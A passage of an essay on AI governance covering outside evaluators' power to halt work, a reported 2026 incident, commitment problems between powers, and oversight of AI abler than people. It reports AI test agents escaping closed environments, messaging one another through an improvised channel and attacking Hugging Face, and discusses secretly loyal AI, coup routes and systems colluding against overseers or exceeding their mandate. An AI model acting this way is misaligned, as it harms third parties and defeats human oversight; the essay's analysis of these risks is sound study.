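METR's team at Anthropic has much better access than Transluce, but it also has no power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare these evaluators with bank supervisors, who are not paid by the bank and can move from questions to warnings to binding orders. They propose adding a clause to the evaluators' contracts that would let an outsider halt a few listed actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside a closed environment.

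### Who could have stopped the OpenAI agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents that were very good at breaking into computers. Some escaped their closed test environments and reached the internet. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they had improvised. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, ran code on its servers and copied private files.

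| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI staff notice agents from separate tests exchanging messages but do not understand what it means | OpenAI's engineers and managers |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders connect suspicious activity with the tests and advise that stopping them "was not required" | The responders' managers |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI repairs it and resumes the tests | Whoever approved the restart |
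| Mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face for about two and a half days | Hugging Face could defend its own systems; OpenAI did not know about the attack |

About a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public, OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. The monitoring software that reads the models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

People inside OpenAI could have stopped the tests at least three times before the attack. They mainly lacked an understanding of the danger and a rule that required them to act on it, rather than the authority to stop. The safety committee's known stops had applied to releases, but these models were still in testing. OpenAI has not published how far the committee's powers extend, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. An evaluator on Transluce's terms might have seen the agents'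 messages if OpenAI had given it access to those tests. The evaluator could then have warned OpenAI's managers and the committee, but the managers could have continued the tests.

A rule fixed in advance would probably have helped more. If any unauthorised internet connection had automatically paused a test until someone outside the team reviewed it, the tests would have stopped in May, provided that staff reported the connection. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that employees who stop work need protection, as on Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the line without being punished.

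California could act only afterwards, suing OpenAI and its foundation on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it resisted the state's requests for details. A judge could order the company to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations, but they show that the foundation's oversight did little to reassure the state, which had relied on it when approving the restructuring.

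### Capture, delay and secrecy

An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if the company it evaluates pays it and can dismiss it. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company with which they have other significant business. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it still needs OpenAI's goodwill to get more access next year. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the companies pay into one fund and that an independent body hire the evaluators. Most people with the necessary skills will still have worked for an AI company or may want to, so Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before anyone moves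 between an AI company and an evaluator.

Evaluators may also have too much to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people can still find serious problems in the areas they examine, but their silence about other areas doesn't mean they approve of them.

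Suppose a company builds a new model every four months and one team of reviewers needs six months for each. The reviewers start on the first model in month 4 and finish the third in month 22, after the company has built its fifth. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". They want companies to publish how long building and checking take, and to say in advance which checks must be finished before the next step. Companies could hire more reviewers or wait. A company that waits alone fears falling behind its rivals, so the paper suggests that binding stops take effect only once an agreed number of companies have signed up.

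A full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers, so companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A reasonable compromise is to publish the conclusions and let an independent body see all the evidence. At OpenAI that body is the safety committee, but all its members except the chair also sit on the company's board. Most of the people who see the unredacted criticism of the company therefore also help run it.

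One fair criticism is that most of these outsiders only give advice. Advice sometimes works, because investors, customers and courts can act on a published warning. Bank supervisors settle far more problems with questions and letters than with orders, though banks take the letters seriously because an order might follow. Formal power is not enough by itself either. The Swiss financial regulator had wide powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

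### A project run by the government

A government that took over AGI development would have more power to stop the work than any evaluator has, but outsiders would find it harder to stop the government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few officials or executives seize power, even in an established democracy. Private companies pose this danger too, but a government project would also have close ties to the armed forces.

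They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone could train a system to be secretly loyal to them, and that loyalty might carry over to the successors it helps build. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into military computers.

Past coups have needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse or raise the alarm. Constitutions did not have to provide this check, and replacing those people with obedient AI systems removes it. Suppose a coup needs 100 people and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI systems do the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The actual figures would differ because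 real conspirators choose their allies carefully and people influence one another.

Some of the proposed checks would restore that chance of refusal. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law rather than whoever is in charge, and independent experts could examine them for secret loyalties before anyone uses them. Governments could buy AI from several suppliers, so that one corrupted system would not control everything. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that a project share its strongest capabilities with several independent groups, including those that oversee it. But wider access would make theft and misuse more likely.

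Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checks on the project's management. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject important steps, such as training a new model or giving AI systems wider permissions. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risk would not be judging their own work. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. A worried employee could send a formal objection anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve it. The project would also plan how to respond if its own members tried to seize power.

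The board would struggle to restrain a president who could dismiss its members at will, and the president is the person most able to misuse the project. Secrecy could also weaken Congress. Before 2013, Senator Ron Wyden knew from secret briefings that the government was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, but secrecy rules let him give the public only vague warnings. The programme continued, and most people learned about it when Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, leaked documents about it. An overseer of a secret AI project would therefore need the power to stop it without first persuading the public.

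## Making the arrangement last

An overseer with the power to stop a dangerous project protects people only as long as it keeps that power. Some writers doubt that divided control of a very powerful technology can last. They expect it to end in either a monopoly or a free-for-all.

*The Buckling World Hypothesis*, a short essay on Bostrom's vulnerable world, explains this fear with a plastic ruler. A ruler pressed lightly at both ends springs straight again after a nudge, but past a certain force it buckles up or down and stays bent. In the essay, the force represents technological progress and the bend represents state power. With modest technology, a tyrant cannot foresee every revolt and rebels cannot easily destroy a state, so societies tend to return to a middle level of state power. With advanced technology, individuals constantly threaten the state, which either watches everyone closely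 enough to prevent any revolt or collapses. Both outcomes are hard to reverse.

The essay gives no data, and it concedes that people, unlike rulers, can resist. Control of nuclear weapons moved in the opposite direction, from an American monopoly that lasted four years to a divided arrangement that has lasted for decades. This is only one technology, and it has an unusually good chokepoint, but it shows that a monopoly can be less stable than divided control.

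### How a single power could emerge

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, which he thinks is "more likely true than not", is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

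One argument for expecting a singleton is that human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection could help a singleton form, though cryptography might hinder it. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could also stop others from catching up. But the historical trend is weak evidence that a singleton will follow, since empires have also broken up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today.

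The hypothesis also allows for shared control, because a singleton can contain many independent groups that vote on its decisions. Those who say the middle is unstable need the narrower claim that one holder will escape all checks. A bad singleton of that kind would be much worse than a badly run country, because it would have no neighbours that people could move to or that could overtake it.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), a forum version of the Forethought note, describes how the first AGI project might become such a power without planning to. Somebody has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then also control any later superintelligence. The board might then be able to automate nearly all of the economy, disarm other countries and prevent them from building a rival system.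 Nobody could force the board to give power back, though it could choose to.

How likely an AI project is to escape outside control depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement continues and how much the project relies on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its government could take it over. Other countries could restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until they got the model's weights. A coalition that included the main chip suppliers would be harder for outsiders to restrain, so its members would have to restrain one another.

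MacAskill and Hadshar think shared control could make autocracy less likely. If each leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting autocracy, and four would have to conspire to impose it, the chance that all four want it is 0.2^4, or 0.16 per cent. This assumes that the leaders' motives are independent, but a war scare could turn all four towards autocracy at once. A reader of the forum version of their work urged designers to reduce correlated failures.

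### How the technology could reach everyone

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms. Under the access effect, a given level of performance takes less compute each year, so more people can afford it. Under the performance effect, the same amount of compute gives better performance, so the developers who spend the most also improve. By the time a small developer reaches a given level of performance, the leader has usually passed it.

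Falling costs make compute limits less effective and spread older abilities without making everyone equally capable. A monopoly and a free-for-all could even exist at the same time. One project might be far ahead of every government while thousands of people used older models to design pathogens. Keeping several developers close to the leader would prevent the monopoly, but stopping the pathogen design would require restricting an ability the leader had long since surpassed.

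### Why a growing holder cannot promise to share

The political scientist Robert Powell shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that states may fight even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and fighting destroys some of what they want. A deal can fail because one side will soon be strong enough to demand a better one.

Suppose A and B share something worth 100 a year. Each would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a fight for all of it, but a fight would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. Fighting now is therefore worth an average of 40 a year to each (0.5 × 80). Both would prefer an even split, which gives each of them 50 a year.

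Suppose that from next year A would have an 80 per cent chance of winning. Fighting would then be worth 64 a year to A, so A would accept nothing less, which leaves at most 36 for B. B does better by fighting now. A would promise B 45 a year forever to prevent this, and B would accept if it could believe the promise. But B knows that A could demand more next year.

| A's chance of winning from next year | What A can then demand | What is left for B | B's average from fighting now | B's better choice |
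|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 52 | 40 | Keep the deal |
| 70% | 56 | 44 | 40 | Keep the deal |
| 75% | 60 | 40 | 40 | Either |
| 80% | 64 | 36 | 40 | Break it now |
| 95% | 76 | 24 | 40 | Break it now |

If A's chance of winning rises by Δ and a fight destroys a fraction *d* of the value, a patient B breaks the deal when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. Here Δ is 0.3 and *d* is 0.2, so B breaks the deal because 0.24 is more than 0.2. B, the declining holder, strikes first because A, the growing holder, cannot bind itself to the deal.

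The speed of a change in power matters as well as its size, because a slower change gives the holders more time to compensate one another. A could offer B the whole 100 a year until the shift is complete. If B values each year's benefits at 97 per cent of the previous year's, this offer fails when the shift takes one or two years but succeeds when it takes three.

A deal is also more likely to last when fighting would be very destructive. If a fight would destroy at least half the value at stake, no shift in power makes breaking the deal worthwhile. This may be why nuclear-armed rivals tolerate large changes in each other's strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it. But they might still risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, as the United States did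 over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are less pessimistic, but they agree that a promise from a country certain to gain a decisive lead would be hard to believe. A sum of money that looks large today might be trivial to that country later, and its leaders might change their aims once they could dominate others. Even an expensive gesture proves little, because an aggressive government would also make one to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

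Rivals are unlikely to be so certain, though. They may doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use that lead to destroy them. If a rival gave each step a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps had happened, it would put its risk of being destroyed at about 12 per cent. Modest reassurance might then be enough to keep it from attacking.

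Holders can also make a deal while nobody knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China should both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of everything. If, for example, the benefit grows with the square root of the share, a guaranteed 20 per cent provides about 45 per cent of the benefit of having everything, while the gamble provides 20 per cent on average. But the winner loses this reason to share once it has won, so the agreement has to bind both sides before then.

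### How long an arrangement has to last

Even a small yearly risk adds up. An arrangement with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 64 per cent chance of collapsing within fifty years (1 − 0.98^50). At 1 per cent a year, the chance is about 39 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, an arrangement would need a yearly risk of about 0.2 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the risk never changes and that nobody rebuilds an arrangement after it collapses. Suppose instead that people have a 20 per cent chance each year of rebuilding a failed arrangement. In the long run, an arrangement with a 2 per cent yearly risk of collapse would then be in place about 91 per cent of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what could happen during the rest of the time, since even one year without controls on an easily made pathogen could be fatal, while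 a few years without satellite cooperation would be a nuisance.

The claim that partial or shared control is unstable has limited force, because anything with a constant chance of permanent failure eventually fails, including a monopoly that could split. If permanent tyranny is the only outcome nobody can reverse, designers should try hardest to prevent it, even if the arrangement fails more often in ways people can repair.

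### Ending dates, exit and assets held abroad

| Design | How it can help | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interim terms with a renegotiation date | Members can start before they agree on everything | One member no longer needs the others by that date |
| Sunset clause | A power ends unless people renew it | They renew it out of habit, or its holder ignores the date |
| Exit right with a notice period | States dare to join, and the rest get a warning | The others do not act on the warning |
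| Assets placed abroad | A member loses something valuable by leaving | The assets are too small, or the member can seize them |

Forethought wants the first AGI project to have interim terms, as Intelsat did, because nobody yet knows how to govern that kind of power. Forethought also wants each country's voting weight to be fixed, because if votes followed population, a country might gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. But fixed weights would go out of date, which is another reason to renegotiate the terms.

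Intelsat's partners expected to be stronger by the second round of talks, but partners in an AGI project might be much weaker by then. They would therefore do better to tie the renegotiation to a technical milestone, reached before the project could ignore them, than to a date ten years away. They also need to decide what happens if the talks fail, because whoever benefits from the old terms has little reason to negotiate if those terms continue.

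The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide, twenty-five years after it took effect, how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent. This removed the danger that the treaty would lapse, but it also meant that countries without nuclear weapons could no longer withhold renewal if the nuclear powers did not disarm.

A sunset clause suits a power better than it suits a ban. When an emergency power lapses, people regain their freedom, but the lapse of a ban on large training runs could start a race among developers. Renewal can also become routine. The US Congress attached expiry dates to 16 surveillance powers in 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

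So that a holder would gain little by leaving the arrangement, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked another state. In the example with two holders, suppose A has promised to leave B 40 a year. Once A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, breaking that promise gains it 4 a year, so the threat of losing assets worth more than that would deter it. At 95 per cent, the assets would have to be worth more than 16 a year.

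Patell and Guest recognise that nobody knows the right amount, and that chips that are very valuable today might matter little to a country with superintelligence. That country might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to attack its victim and the host at the same time. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such a plan today.

### North Korea and the internet's naming system

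The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with reasons. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union, explain in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) that the two countries took most of this wording from the 1963 test ban treaty. The two countries added the requirement to notify the Security Council so that it could act if a departure threatened peace.

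In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing what it called biased inspectors and an American military exercise with South Korea. It suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December 2002 and ordered its inspectors out five days later. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 days of notice in 1993. It also said that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons (PBS, 2003).

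Bunn and Timerbaev think North Korea's reasons for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fell well short of the treaty's standard. But the UN Security Council did not act, because China and Russia preferred negotiation and China would probably have vetoed an order. North Korea did not test a bomb until October 2006, so other countries had far longer to respond than the three months' notice the treaty requires, and a longer notice period would have achieved little.

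When North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it kept a reactor, used fuel and a plant for separating plutonium, because they were all on its own territory. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to reserve the right to take it back from any country that leaves the treaty. That could deter a country that depends on imports, but North Korea had built its main plutonium plants itself.

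The US government gave up its role in the internet's naming system much more smoothly. ICANN managed the system's central records under a contract with the Department of Commerce, which checked each change to the root zone before Verisign made it. In March 2014 the department said it would let the contract expire if internet companies, engineers and users produced a suitable replacement. It ruled out any plan that put governments in charge.

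The replacement took longer than expected, so the department extended the contract by a year. The new rules let groups representing different parts of the internet reject ICANN's budget and dismiss its board. Four American states sued to stop the change, but a federal judge refused to block it. The contract ended on 1 October 2016, and the naming system carried on as before.

The US Commerce Department set conditions for ending its oversight of ICANN and waited until people had built a replacement. The check it gave up was mostly clerical. It had little to gain from staying, and foreign resentment of American control might have led other governments to build a rival system. ICANN also remained in California, under American law. The case shows that a powerful state can hand over authority in an orderly way, but not that it would give up a military advantage.

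### When an AI system is abler than its overseers

Both cases involved people overseeing other people. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of accountable government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Central banks fit this assumption. Legislators may know less about money than the bankers, but with expert help they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's head and eventually choose a new one. If the bank explains itself badly, they can still check inflation and eventually replace the head.

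Rost then imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one matter, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People can override it and must regularly renew its authority. Even if the system tries to do its job, he argues, explanation, questioning and punishment all become unreliable, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work. For the same reason, people could not effectively contest the system's decisions, so they would lack freedom as non-domination however well it treated them.

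A fixed mandate might not hold either. Legislatures could give the system more tasks because it had done earlier ones well. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate and people might approve afterwards. Because most large problems overlap, there would usually be a plausible reason to expand its authority.

A critic could call this circular, because Rost tests the system against theories that require people to understand how they are governed, and a system beyond human understanding is bound to fail. Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, which they would not do if he had rigged them. This is a fair defence of the tests, but it does not settle whether people must understand a government for it to be legitimate. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this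 view, people could judge an AI system by its results. Rost answers that a much more capable system could also influence the results by which people judged it.

Much depends on whether checking an answer is easier than finding it. Simple software can check a formal mathematical proof that no person could have discovered, but nobody can promptly check a claim that a policy will prevent a war in thirty years. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes, and having several systems with different aims check one another. These checks would help less if developers trained the systems in similar ways, because the systems might make the same mistakes or cooperate against their overseers.

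An AI system that keeps improving is also in A's position in the example with two holders. Its overseers have the most influence at the start, so they should set limits, test the means of shutting it down and schedule the first renewal while they can still judge its work.

### Signs of decay

An observer could check for drift towards monopoly by tracking how much of the compute and the best models each holder has. The number of holders can mislead, since five companies with the same main investor may act as one. A widening gap between the leader and the rest is more worrying, especially if it will become decisive before the next renegotiation. Signs of drift towards a free-for-all include restricted abilities appearing in open-weight models, falling black-market prices, and excluded countries starting to make the controlled input themselves.

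A check can also stop working while its rules stay the same. Overseers may renew a power without debate, approve emergency actions only afterwards or rely on figures from the body they oversee. An observer could apply Rosenbacke and colleagues' four tests of control every year and look for a decline. But if overseers change fewer decisions, that might only mean that those who hold the power are behaving better.

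A holder that plans to leave may delay inspectors, bring assets home or destroy evidence. In 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer establish the fuel's history, according to the IAEA. Each of these acts can have an innocent explanation, and governments that want to avoid a quarrel will tend to accept it. Before they know who will be under suspicion, members can agree which signs will trigger an inspection or a meeting, which makes such explanations harder to accept.
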